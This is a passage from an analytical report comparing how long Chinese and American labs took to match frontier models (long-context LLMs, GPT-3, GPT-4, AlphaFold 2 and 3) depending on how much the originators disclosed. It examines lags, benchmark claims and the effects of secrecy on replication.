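| 100,000 tokens (Claude, 11 May 2023) | Kimi, China | October 2023 | 100,000–110,000 | 5 |
| | Baichuan2-192K, China | 30 October 2023 | 192,000 | 6 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo, US | 6 November 2023 | 128,000 | 6 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro, US | 15 February 2024 | 128,000 as standard | 9 |
| 1 million tokens (Gemini 1.5, 15 February 2024) | Kimi, China | 18 March 2024 | 1.0–1.1 million | 1 |
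| | GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M, China | 5 June 2024 | 1 million | 4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Turbo, China | November 2024 | 1 million | 9 |
| | Qwen2.5-1M and MiniMax-01, China | January 2025 | 1 million or more | 11 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, US | August 2025 | 1 million | 18 |

Chinese companies first matched an advertised context length of 100,000 tokens after five months, and one of a million tokens after one month. Both times, a Chinese company reached that length before OpenAI. Baichuan passed 100,000 tokens a week before OpenAI did with GPT-4 Turbo.

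Moonshot is unlikely to have copied Google in the month between their announcements. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi Supports 2 Million Characters Input* dates Moonshot's to 18 March 2024, 32 days after Google's. Moonshot had specialised in long inputs since Kimi's launch, so it had probably done much of the work before Gemini 1.5 appeared. Jiang's *Alibaba-backed Moonshot AI claims breakthrough in expanded Chinese-character prompt for Kimi chatbot* reports that the feature was at first open only to invited users, though Google's was also a limited preview.

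Anthropic's 18-month lag, by contrast, overstates how long it needed to match Google. Willison (2025), in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, welcomed the company's "catching up" with Google and OpenAI, but he also quoted its March 2024 announcement that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens and that it might offer this to selected customers. If that was accurate, Anthropic had the capability within weeks of Google and chose not to sell it widely. Long inputs are expensive to process, and when Anthropic released the feature, its prices varied with prompt length. Release dates for long windows therefore partly reflect what a company is willing to pay for, which weakens the comparison between Chinese and American followers.

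GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M matched the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro but was a weaker model. It was an experimental version of a small model with 9 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues gave the standard chat version a score of 72.4 on the MMLU exam questions, against 85.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a much larger model, with 456 billion parameters and a million-token window, and claims performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The better estimate of the lag is 11 months for a strong general model with open weights and a window of that length.

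### How the followers did it

The later Chinese teams published enough to show what they built on. Zeng and colleagues cited Meta's Position Interpolation paper for GLM-4's longer window, and added training on long texts and on following instructions about them. Zhipu had also moved quickly with its earlier ChatGLM2-6B, from June 2023, which raised the window from about 2,000 tokens to 32,000 using FlashAttention, a published way to compute attention with less memory.

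Alibaba gave the fullest account. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1M in five stages, on texts of up to about 4,000, 32,000, 65,000, 131,000 and 262,000 tokens. During training, they raised the 10,000 in the RoPE formula to 10 million, which makes the pairs rotate more slowly. Meta had made a similar change in Code Llama in 2023. In the last three stages, three-quarters of the texts were the maximum length for that stage. The team also made artificial exercises, such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order, because ordinary text seldom requires a model to connect distant passages.

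In the last step, Alibaba extended Qwen2.5-1M's context window from 262,000 tokens to a million without further training. It combined YaRN's attention adjustment with Dual Chunk Attention, which renumbers tokens so that no two are numbered further apart than in training. The model therefore uses a Chinese method for encoding token positions and extensions by American and Chinese researchers, nearly all of it public.

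MiniMax reduced the work of attention by removing softmax, the function that converts scores into weights, from most of its model's layers. Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys first, which produces the table of n² scores, and then applies softmax. Without softmax, the model can multiply keys by values first, so the work grows with n × d² instead of n² × d. For a million tokens and d = 128, that is about 7,800 times less. MiniMax used a version of this called lightning attention in seven of every eight layers and ordinary attention in the eighth. It also adapted Ring Attention to spread the text over its chips. MiniMax was by then contributing new methods as well as using published ones, since members of its team had invented lightning attention. The underlying idea was nine years old, but MiniMax described its model as the first successful use of it at large scale.

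### Advertised and usable length

A model may accept a million tokens and still miss most of what is in them. The simplest test is to hide one fact in a long text and ask the model for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the fact 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens, according to Pichai and Hassabis. Baichuan reported 100% within its model's 192,000-token window, according to KrASIA. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-Turbo scored 100% at a million tokens on passkey retrieval, a variant in which the hidden fact is a number.

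These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the version of the passkey test that Chen and colleagues used hides the number among a few sentences about grass, sky and sun repeated over and over, which makes it stand out. Yang and colleagues also found that, with Dual Chunk Attention added, two Qwen models trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens could find the number over 80% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens.

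RULER is harder. It asks for several hidden facts at once, or for the most common words in a text. Yang and colleagues published these scores in January 2025:

| Model | Advertised window | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, US | 128,000 | 96.6 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, US | 128,000 | 95.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, US | 128,000 | 96.5 | 66.6 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M, China | 1 million | 94.7 | 83.1 |
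| Qwen2.5-Turbo, China | 1 million | 97.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, China | 1 million | 97.5 | 92.2 |

All six did worse on the longer texts, and two of the American models lost almost a third of their score at the length they advertised. The Chinese models lost less, but they were tested at 128,000 tokens, only about an eighth of their advertised window. On LV-Eval, which requires a model to combine many scattered pieces of evidence, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M fell from 54.5 at 16,000 tokens to 43.3 at 256,000, and GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M fell from 46.4 to 37.0. GPT-4o mini had already fallen from 52.9 to 40.7 at 128,000.

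For windows of around 100,000 tokens, the Chinese models' advantage went beyond advertised length. In October 2023, Baichuan cited the American-led LongEval test to claim that its model understood long texts better than Claude 2 (Jiang, *Chinese AI start-up Baichuan claims to beat Anthropic, OpenAI*). Zeng and colleagues later tested GLM-4 on LongBench-Chat, whose inputs run from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. GLM-4 scored 87.3 in English and 84.0 in Chinese, against 87.7 and 82.7 for Claude 3 Opus. These are all claimed matches, since the Chinese labs ran the tests or chose which results to cite.

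The evidence is thinner at a million tokens. Alibaba's RULER tests stopped at 128,000 tokens and its LV-Eval tests at 256,000, and neither set included Gemini. *MiniMax-01* claims a clear lead over other models on RULER beyond 200,000 tokens, but this is again the developer's own comparison. None of these results dates a measured match with Gemini 1.5 at its full context length, and Moonshot's 2026 scores for Kimi K3 don't include long-context tests.

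### A mixed grade

Grade 3 is the fairest overall label for this case, because some components were public and followers had to work out the rest. Judged only by what Anthropic and Google revealed, it would be grade 4. But within five months of Claude's announcement, outsiders had published Position Interpolation, YaRN and Ring Attention, and the first two build on a position method that came from China. Followers still had to find suitable long texts, choose a training schedule and make the product affordable to run.

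It is an unusual grade 3, because the components did not come from the originators. Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's and Google's announcements whether Claude or Gemini used any of these methods. The short lags therefore suggest only that a lab cannot keep a long lead by not publishing when others are working openly on the same problem. We cannot infer much from them about how long Chinese labs would have needed if nobody had published a way to lengthen the context window.

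## GPT-3 and GPT-4: from a published recipe to a withheld one

OpenAI published most of the recipe for GPT-3 in May 2020 and almost none of the recipe for GPT-4 in March 2023. Both came from the same company and each was the strongest general language model of its day, so they make an unusually clean comparison. Chinese labs seem to have matched GPT-4 in about 14 months and GPT-3 in about 26, the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy slowed them down, although both figures are shaky.

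### What OpenAI published about GPT-3

GPT-3 was a dense model with 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its most striking ability was few-shot learning: it could attempt a new task after seeing a handful of worked examples in its input, with no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave the number of layers, their width, the learning rate and the batch size for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. It also listed the training data by source: 60% filtered web pages, 22% a more selective web collection, 16% two collections of books, and 3% Wikipedia.

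The recipe went down to small details. To clean up the web pages, OpenAI trained a classifier to score each page on how closely it resembled text of known quality. It then kept the page if

random draw > 1 − score

The draw came from a Pareto distribution with α = 9, which mostly produces numbers close to zero. A page that scored 0.99 had a 91% chance of staying in, compared with 42% for one that scored 0.9 and less than 3% for one that scored 0.5.

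The paper also gave the training compute, which anyone can check with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this comes to about 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, training code and data. It identified the book collections only as Books1 and Books2. The paper only outlines how the team split the model across GPUs, one of the hardest parts of training it. Its contributions list mentions fast GPU code and memory savings for low-precision training, but the paper explains neither. GPT-3 therefore fits grade 2, a published method without code or weights. Outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's service, and access was limited at first.

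### Chinese models of similar size and similar quality

Chinese labs soon built models with more parameters than GPT-3, but it took them longer to build one that was demonstrably as good.

| Model | Announced | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Training compute (GPT-3: 3.1 × 10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 11 | 207 billion | 0.5 × 10²³ |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 245 billion | 3.5 × 10²³ |
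| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 26 | 130 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) described a model trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. They chose an architecture similar to OpenAI's and used a simpler version of the quality filter in the GPT-3 paper's appendix, which they cited. OpenAI's data was mostly English, and the team knew of only three Chinese text collections larger than 100 gigabytes, so they built their own, reducing about 80 terabytes of raw text to 1.1 terabytes.

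PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but almost certainly weaker, since it was trained with about a sixth as much compute. The team published few-shot test results only for the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, is harder to judge. Inspur used 2,128 GPUs to train it on 5 terabytes of Chinese text, and *Yuan 1.0* (2021) reports the best results to date on two Chinese benchmarks, ZeroCLUE and FewCLUE. The model used slightly more training compute than GPT-3 and may well have been as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, but those benchmarks don't compare the two directly. *YUAN 2.0* (2023), from the same developers, reports that Yuan 1.0 struggled with coding and calculation, and attributes this to a shortage of logical material in its training data.

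GLM-130B has the best claim to have matched GPT-3. Tsinghua University and Zhipu trained the model on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that it beat the original GPT-3 by 0.9 percentage points on the MMLU exam questions and by 5 points on LAMBADA, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. This is a claimed match, because the team ran the comparison itself. The team also devoted 5% of the training to question-and-answer datasets and similar exercises, which GPT-3's training did not include in that form and which may have helped on some tests.

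The GLM-130B team ran into the gaps in OpenAI's account. They adopted GPT-3's layer width of 12,288, but listed its method for keeping training stable as "undisclosed". They had more than 30 failed trials and spent months investigating sudden jumps in the model's error. They traced many of these to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Early in training, its gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change, were often far larger than those of other layers. The remedy was to replace each embedding with

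α × embedding + (1 − α) × frozen copy of the embedding

The two parts add up to the original embedding, so the model's output stays the same. But gradients don't flow through the frozen copy, and with α = 0.1 the embedding layer gets only a tenth of its usual gradient. The trick came from CogView, an earlier Chinese image model. The team may have lost some of those months because of OpenAI's silence, although Meta and the international BigScience project had similar trouble when they trained models of this size.

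### Estimates of what publication saved

Ben Cottier tried to measure such delays in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He did case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like" by his definition, meaning dense text-predicting models trained with at least 10²³ operations. The other two were PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, which volunteers at EleutherAI built. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

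| Effect | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replication compute saved because OpenAI published its settings | 8% | 1–20% |
| Time EleutherAI saved by reusing those settings | 1 month | 0–3 months |
| Time EleutherAI lost for lack of public training code | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Time Meta lost for the same reason | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Time EleutherAI lost for lack of large datasets and the code to prepare them | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

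Cottier attributed the difference between Meta and EleutherAI to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. He concluded that limited access to compute had held followers back most, and limited expertise second most. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million. Two years later, Meta trained OPT-175B in an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. That cost $1.7 million, partly because Meta used newer chips.

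These are Cottier's careful guesses, and the intervals reflect his confidence, not a statistical margin of error. The 8% figure, for example, rests on only two people's estimates of how much of a project's compute goes to finding good settings. Cottier's intuition was about 35%, while an expert suggested about 10%. He gave the expert's estimate three times as much weight, which produced 16%, and then halved it because a follower could have started from other labs' published settings. Elsewhere in the study, he estimated that the settings saved EleutherAI two weeks, half the figure in his summary. He also first judged OPT-175B about as good as GPT-3, then added a note in January 2023 that it was very likely much worse.

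None of the time estimates is for a Chinese lab, either. A well-staffed lab such as Huawei's might resemble Meta, and a university team might be closer to EleutherAI.

The estimates are still useful for judging orders of magnitude. Even if every delay for EleutherAI was as long as its upper limit, the missing code and data delayed it by about eight months, and secrecy about the settings would have added three more. For Meta, the upper limit for the code is six weeks. Publishing this much could explain a difference of a few months between two lags, but hardly a difference of a year at a large company.

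A bigger secret may have been that the approach worked at all. Cottier guessed that, without OpenAI's papers, another lab would have taken six months (with an interval of 1 to 18 months) to discover GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them. A company reveals that secret when it shows the model to the public, even if it writes little about the method.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

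OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

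The report does include one substantial technical result. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, using the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the model's error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the resulting prediction of GPT-4's error was very accurate. A follower could learn from this that large training runs were predictable enough to justify the cost. But OpenAI drew its charts on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1, so they don't show how much compute GPT-4 used.

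Nearly all the other technical content covers what GPT-4 could do, such as scoring 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is grade 4 because OpenAI sold access to the model but withheld the recipe.

OpenAI also kept the model itself private for seven months. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and launched on 14 March 2023. OpenAI wrote that it spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and further development, partly because it feared an early launch would speed up the race between labs. A Chinese match in May 2024 came about 14 months after the launch, but about 21 months after training ended. GPT-3 had a delay too, of about four months by Cottier's estimate, so counting from the end of training doesn't change which model's lag was longer.

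### The leaked architecture

Outsiders immediately began estimating GPT-4's size and training data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the month GPT-4 came out, used OpenAI's chart and published scaling laws to estimate that a dense model would have required about 28 trillion training tokens, far more than any lab had reported using. A mixture of experts with about 1.1 trillion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens looked more realistic. The news site Semafor also reported that March that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters.

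In June 2023, the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz said in a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. In July, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis said that GPT-4 had 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, used two of them to process each token, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The total is near 1.8 trillion parameters in both accounts, but the number of experts differs. Neither account came with documents that outsiders could check, and OpenAI did not confirm them.

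The SemiAnalysis figures are consistent with each other. The firm put the active parameters at about 280 billion per token. Multiplying that by 13 trillion tokens and by six gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. The match is weak confirmation, because estimates made after July 2023 may draw on the leak. GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts with well over a trillion parameters, but the finer details are uncertain.

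It is unclear whether the leak helped anyone in China. Chinese labs had been building mixtures of experts since 2021, so they didn't need the leak to learn how. They may have learned that the design was good enough for the best model in the world, which could have persuaded a lab to adopt it. But the leaked figures left out much of what makes a model good, such as the exact data and the work done after the main training run.

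### The 14-month lag

Epoch AI puts the longest gap between American and Chinese models since 2023 at 14 months. That gap most likely began with GPT-4, which led the field at the start of that period. If so, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came out in about May 2024.

DeepSeek-V2, released on 6 May, fits the timing best, but the identification is uncertain because the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-Large a week later and Alibaba released Qwen2-72B on 7 June. DeepSeek also reported an MMLU score of only 78.5 for V2, well below GPT-4's, so if V2 did pass GPT-4 on a combined index, it did so because of its scores on other tests.

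The lag is also less precise than it sounds. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a margin of error from 118.6 to 130.4, and the June 2023 version scores 121.7. Epoch AI found that models without explicit reasoning improved by about six points a year, so the four-point gap between the two versions equals about eight months of progress. A lab that was catching up could therefore match the June version many months before the March version.

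Chinese companies claimed a match much sooner. When Baidu launched ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out, its chief executive, Robin Li, said the model was in no way inferior to GPT-4.

| Type of match | GPT-3 (grade 2) | GPT-4 (grade 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First Chinese model with more parameters | 11 months | Not comparable, as the size is secret |
| Claimed match | 16 months in Chinese, 26 in English | 7 months |
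| Measured match | No equivalent date | About 14 months |

GPT-3's 26 months are counted to a claimed match and GPT-4's 14 to a measured one. Claims usually come before measured matches, so the comparison if anything understates the difference. GPT-4 took longer to match than GPT-3 only if PanGu-α counts as a match for GPT-3, which is hard to defend given PanGu-α's training compute.

### Why the more open model took longer to match

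One possible explanation is that few people saw how important GPT-3 was. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalled that most observers, himself included, were surprised that making a model so much larger still improved it. Even Google and its London lab DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, so Cottier concluded that they had been held back by not realising how useful such models were. By March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, people in the field widely recognised their importance.

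Late recognition can't fully explain the delay in China, however. Huawei and its partners had designed, trained and written up PanGu-α within 11 months of the GPT-3 paper, so they must have grasped its importance quickly. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 five weeks later. These groups built very large models early but didn't train them for long enough. They may have learned from GPT-3 that size mattered but underestimated how much training was needed, or they may have lacked the chips to train for longer.

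GLM-130B's timeline suggests that access to chips held the team back. The team trained the model on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100s each, which it could use for only 60 days. Zhipu agreed in late April 2022 to pay for the computing, training ran from 6 May to 3 July, and the team announced the model on 4 August. The team had done months of preparation by then, but the date of the match depended heavily on when somebody paid for the servers. A more complete paper from OpenAI would have spared the team some failed trials, but it would not have got them the servers any sooner.

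Chinese labs could raise money much more easily after ChatGPT. Moonshot, Baichuan and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023, and established companies made language models a priority. Many well-funded Chinese labs were therefore trying to match GPT-4 from the start, whereas the few large projects that followed GPT-3 had other aims. PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, for instance, were designed for Chinese text, so their developers weren't trying to match GPT-3 in English.

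Labs trying to match GPT-4 also had more published work to draw on, because much of the field kept publishing after OpenAI stopped. DeepMind's 2022 research on how to balance model size against training data implied that a lab could equal GPT-3 with about a third of its compute. Nvidia and Microsoft had released software for training large models across many GPUs, and Meta published detailed papers on its LLaMA models in 2023. A lab could assemble a good recipe from this work without knowing GPT-4's. Part of the 14-month lag therefore reflects what other labs disclosed, and it might have been longer if they had all been as secretive as OpenAI.

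Google's record offers a rough check on these explanations. DeepMind finished training Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, though it didn't announce the model for another year. Google claimed to have beaten GPT-4 with Gemini Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's launch. Its shortest lag therefore grew by only two months after OpenAI stopped publishing, and by this comparison, secrecy accounts for at most that much. But Google also reorganised its labs and made language models a much higher priority in between, which could have hidden a larger effect. Google already had plenty of chips in 2020, unlike most Chinese labs, so money and computing power are a better explanation than disclosure for why the Chinese lag shrank.

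## AlphaFold 2 and 3: disclosure in stages

Google's DeepMind disclosed its protein models AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 in stages. AlphaFold's task changed much less between these versions than the market for language models did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Outsiders had only an outline of AlphaFold 2 for seven and a half months, and the best-known attempt to match it fell short. For AlphaFold 3, they had the method but no code for six months, and Baidu claimed to have matched most of its results in less than four months.

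### Scoring a predicted structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of residues. One common measure of accuracy, the TM-score, lays the prediction over the real structure and averages over all L residues:

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

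Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of residue i, and d₀ is a reference distance that grows with the protein's length. For a protein of 100 residues, d₀ is about 3.7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A prediction for that protein scores about 0.8 if every residue is off by 1.8 ångströms, and about 0.9 if every residue is off by 1.2.

Other scores cover proteins bound to other molecules. DockQ rates the predicted contact between two proteins from 0 to 1. The usual pass mark is 0.23, and anything above 0.8 counts as high quality. For a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, a prediction usually counts as successful if its error is under 2 ångströms.

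### What outsiders built from an outline

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2 on 30 November 2020 at CASP14. CASP is a blind test, held every two years, in which groups predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. AlphaFold 2's summed score was 244.0, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second with 92.1.

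*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists what DeepMind disclosed at the conference. AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins, which carry information about shape because positions that mutate together often touch. It used attention to connect distant residues. One track processed the sequences, another processed a map of the distances between residues, and the two repeatedly exchanged information. Another part of the network refined the 3D coordinates, and DeepMind trained the whole network together. Disclosing these details counts as grade 3 on the disclosure scale.

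Baek and colleagues, who worked with Baker, tried many ways of combining these ideas. They first built a two-track network, then added a third track for 3D coordinates that exchanged information with the other two throughout. The result, RoseTTAFold, had an average TM-score of about 0.8 on the CASP14 proteins, against about 0.9 for AlphaFold 2. On 15 May 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind's presentation, RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO, a continuous blind test. Over the next five weeks it beat all the other servers in the comparison, which did not include AlphaFold 2, on 69 medium and hard proteins.

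Besides missing the recipe, the team had limited GPU memory, which forced it to train on fragments totalling 260 residues and to use only the top 1,000 related sequences, when more than 10,000 were often available. DeepMind had reported running several GPUs for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold took about 10 minutes on one GPU for a smaller protein, after a search of an hour and a half. Some of the accuracy gap was therefore probably due to the difference in compute.

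The laboratory's next version gives a good idea of what the outline had lacked. RoseTTAFold2 (2023) matched AlphaFold 2 on single proteins after the team adopted several features of DeepMind's published method:

- a measure of training error taken from each residue's own point of view;
- recycling, which feeds the network's output back in as input, during training;
- extra training on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted;
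- a way of keeping the distances among any three residues consistent with one another.

In 2021, Baek and colleagues came close to the second of these. They fed predicted structures back into the finished network, which produced some better structures, but the network could not reliably identify them.

### Chinese systems after the paper and code

DeepMind published the full method on 15 July 2021 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). It also released code and trained weights, which makes AlphaFold 2 grade 1 from that date. Any Chinese lab could then get the capability by running the model, without developing its own.

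Training a new version was harder because DeepMind had left out the training code. In *Uni-Fold*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), from the Beijing company DP Technology and Peking University, complained that this stopped others from developing or adapting the model. DP Technology had modified DeepMind's code and added the missing training code. BestHub's *How Uni‑Fold + Alibaba PAI Boost Protein Structure Prediction to 6.6k Amino Acids* dates Uni-Fold's first release to December 2021, five months after DeepMind's paper. A rewritten version followed in August 2022, with claims of comparable or better accuracy on recent structures without close templates.

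Baidu's version came out in July 2022. *HelixFold* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 2 on CASP14 and CAMEO proteins. Baidu also cut the training time from about 11 days to 7.5.

Both are claimed matches, and matching AlphaFold 2 was probably easier than the 12 months they took suggest. A lab that could download AlphaFold 2 had little reason to rush to release a copy that was no more accurate. Both teams also worked on making training faster, and DP Technology's rewritten version cut training time to about four days.

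### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ligands and ions. DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, previewed it on 31 October 2023, reporting scores but not the method. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), published on 8 May 2024, described the method and included pseudocode and training settings.

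AlphaFold 3 processed related sequences more simply than AlphaFold 2 and replaced the part that produced 3D coordinates with a diffusion module. In training, this module receives atom positions with random noise added and learns to recover the true ones. To make a prediction, it starts from noise and removes it step by step. Abramson and colleagues could therefore drop most of the special rules that AlphaFold 2 needed for protein geometry.

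DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, an earlier model, because AlphaFold 3 tended to predict definite shapes for parts of a protein that have none. DeepMind had already released AlphaFold-Multimer, so other labs could make similar data.

DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code and weights, which makes it grade 2 at publication. Outsiders could use it only through a web server, for non-commercial work. DeepMind said this balanced research access against commercial interests, according to a Nature report quoted by Human Progress. Scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results, and DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024, but gave the weights only to academics who asked for them.

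By then, Baidu, ByteDance and the San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery had built their own versions of AlphaFold 3, as Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024) noted. Baidu's *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (30 August 2024) claimed to match AlphaFold 3 on ligands and nucleic acids but acknowledged that it was behind on complexes of several proteins. Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September and reported that it placed 77% of ligands correctly on the PoseBusters test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. ByteDance's January 2025 report on *Protenix* claimed state-of-the-art results for proteins with ligands, with nucleic acids and with other proteins.

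Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came out within days of DeepMind's code, too soon to have depended on it. According to Ouyang, the MIT team wanted an equivalent of AlphaFold 3 that companies could also use.

These claims may have been overstated. In February 2026, 21 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper, a Nature reporter wrote only that models patterned on AlphaFold 3 had "come close to fully matching its performance" (Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*). Comparisons also depend on how many predictions each model may make. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's top-ranked antibody predictions kept improving as the number of runs increased to 1,000, far more than the usual five.

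### Lags before and after each release

| Follower | Date | Months after first showing | Months after method published | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaFold 2** (shown November 2020, method and code July 2021) | | | | |
| RoseTTAFold, US | May 2021 | 5.5 | Before publication | Below AlphaFold 2 |
| Uni-Fold, China | December 2021 | 12 | 5 | First trainable version |
| HelixFold, China | July 2022 | 19 | 12 | Claimed match |
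| Uni-Fold rewritten, China | August 2022 | 20 | 13 | Claimed match |
| **AlphaFold 3** (shown October 2023, method May 2024, code November 2024) | | | | |
| HelixFold3, China | August 2024 | 10 | 4 | Claimed match, except on protein complexes |
| Chai-1, US | September 2024 | 10 | 4 | Claimed match on ligands |
| Boltz-1, US | November 2024 | 13 | 6 | Claimed match |
| Protenix, China | January 2025 (scores) | 14 | 8 | Claimed match |

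Withholding AlphaFold 3's code did little to slow the fastest followers, since three companies had working versions before DeepMind released the code. Withholding the method may have slowed them more. Baidu did not claim to have matched AlphaFold 3 in the six months between the preview and the paper, but it did so less than four months after the paper. RoseTTAFold's results also suggest that withholding the method matters, because an expert team working from an outline of AlphaFold 2 came close to its performance but matched it only after the team could read the details.

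Chinese and American companies also took about the same time to follow AlphaFold 3. The Chinese model HelixFold3 and the American model Chai-1 came out within two weeks of each other, so Chinese labs had no visible disadvantage.

Chinese labs took longer to claim a match for AlphaFold 2, which came with code, than for AlphaFold 3, which did not. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if withholding slowed them down. A likely reason is that withholding a model can give rivals a motive to copy it. Companies could download AlphaFold 2 for free, but any that wanted to use AlphaFold 3 commercially had to build their own version.

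### Why the test is not clean

When a lab discloses a technique in stages, the originator and the task stay almost constant, unlike in the earlier cases. But at each later stage, followers have had more time as well as more information. Baker's group might eventually have caught up with AlphaFold 2 without the paper, but nobody can tell how much longer that would have taken.

Chinese labs' reproductions of AlphaFold 3 also drew on earlier reproductions of AlphaFold 2. Baidu built HelixFold3 on its earlier HelixFold work, and ByteDance's *Protenix* repository credits OpenFold, an academic reproduction of AlphaFold 2, for some of its modules. The four-month lag for AlphaFold 3 therefore depended partly on how much DeepMind had disclosed about AlphaFold 2.

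Advances in protein prediction are also unusually easy to match. The main training data is public, and the compute is modest. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores, a sixteenth of the number Google used for GShard. Academic norms limited the secrecy too, since scientists' complaints led DeepMind to promise within weeks that it would release the code. Some groups may have waited for the code instead of starting their own version, which would have lengthened the lags.

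Teams with the same information still took very different amounts of time to produce their own versions of AlphaFold 3. The academic team behind OpenFold released a preview of its version, OpenFold3, in October 2025, 17 months after the paper and more than a year after Baidu released its own. Staff, money and priorities can evidently change the lag by more than releasing the code did.

### IsoDDE, a successor with no published method

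On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a drug-design system called IsoDDE and published its results but not its method. The company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at placing ligands in the structures least like its training data, and made 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions on 334 difficult antibody structures. Outsiders could not use the model, so IsoDDE is grade 5.

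The company's president, Max Jaderberg, told Nature that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts, and the company had no plans to explain how. Specialists disagreed about where the advantage came from. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders could not tell how much extra data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making gains with public data. If the advantage came from private data, as del Alamo suspected, even a full description of the algorithm might not let a follower match IsoDDE.

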